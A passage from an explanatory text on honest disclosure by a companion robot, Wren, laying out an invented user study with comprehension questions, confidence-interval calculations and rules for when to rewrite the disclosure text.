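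The argument is harder to apply to someone with dementia, who may find comfort in Wren and be upset again by every reminder that it isn't alive. That is a reason to remind them less often, but it doesn't justify a false answer when they ask.

Disclosure can also interrupt an encounter that is going well, as Pepper's transcripts did for the museum visitors, though the maker can choose when the robot discloses. Buxton (2019) leaves open whether robots can be useful social companions while staying transparent about their internal processes. The experiments with children suggest that they can, at least for one meeting.

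### A test for Wren's disclosure

In this invented study, the maker recruits 80 people who resemble its customers and have never used Wren. It randomly chooses 40 to hear Wren's spoken opening and read the fact sheet. The other 40 hear only "I am an AI" and get the ordinary setup guide. The comparison group is necessary because people can guess some answers from common sense and learn others by using the robot.

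Both groups spend half an hour with Wren. They then put the fact sheet away and predict what would happen in situations like these:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| You ask Wren for ten things with the television on. About how many will it get wrong? | Four |
| You say "Forget my face". Does the maker still have your conversations? | Yes, for up to 30 days |
| You fall and can't reach the phone. Can you rely on Wren to get help? | No |
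| A plumber visits for the first time. Does Wren scan his face? | Yes, unless someone has switched recognition off |
| How will you find out that a remote operator has connected? | Wren will say so |

People choose from several answers to each question, including "I don't know", and say how sure they are. Someone who is wrongly sure that Wren would call for help probably won't buy an alarm, but someone who doesn't know may buy one.

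To test whether people use Wren correctly, the maker switches the television on and asks each person to have Wren set a medicine reminder. An observer notes whether they turn the television off first or check the reminder afterwards. The maker could also have Wren make a claim that contradicts the fact sheet, such as "I can hear you perfectly", to see who believes it, and should explain this to participants afterwards. The maker asks about trust and liking last, so that these questions don't influence the rest of the test.

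Suppose 31 of the 40 people with the disclosure answer the question about "Forget my face" correctly, compared with 19 of the 40 without it. The shares are 0.775 and 0.475, a difference of 30 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for a difference between two groups is approximately

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The estimated difference here is 30 percentage points, plus or minus 20, so it could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 50 points. The disclosure very probably helped, but the maker can't tell how much. To reliably detect a difference of 15 points, the maker would need about 170 people in each group.

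The maker should decide before the test which results will send the text back for rewriting. These would be reasonable rules:

- The interval for the difference includes zero, so the maker can't show that the text helps.
- Fewer than 36 of the 40 people with the disclosure correctly answer a question where a mistake could injure someone.
- A particular wrong answer is clearly more common with the disclosure than without it, which suggests that the text is causing the mistake.
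- Many of the people who answer wrongly are sure that they are right.

Under the second rule, the maker would have to revise the text if only 31 of 40 people answered the question about falls correctly, even if that were a 30-point improvement. A score of 36 out of 40 is only a minimum, because its Wilson interval starts at 77 percent. The maker should ask more people that question before relying on the result.

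If people now trust Wren less to do things it does badly, that is not a reason to rewrite the statement. If they like Wren less, the maker can try friendlier wording but must keep the fact in.

Everyone then takes Wren home for four weeks and answers new versions of the questions. Suppose 24 of the 40 people with the disclosure now answer the "Forget my face" question correctly, as do 20 of the 40 without it. The difference is 10 points, with an interval from about −12 to 32, so the maker can no longer tell whether the disclosure makes a difference. If people have also become more confident, they are in the same position as the nursing staff. The maker should also count anyone who gave up on Wren and didn't return, since they may be the people who understood or liked it least.

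If people understood the opening statement at first and then forgot it, improving it won't help much. A reminder at the moment of deletion would probably help more.

The maker should also ask the nine people who got the question wrong on the first day why they answered as they did. Suppose six say they thought "delete your template" meant deleting everything Wren had stored about them. The maker then adds "This does not delete your conversations" to the sheet and tests the new version on 80 new people, because the first 80 have already seen the question.
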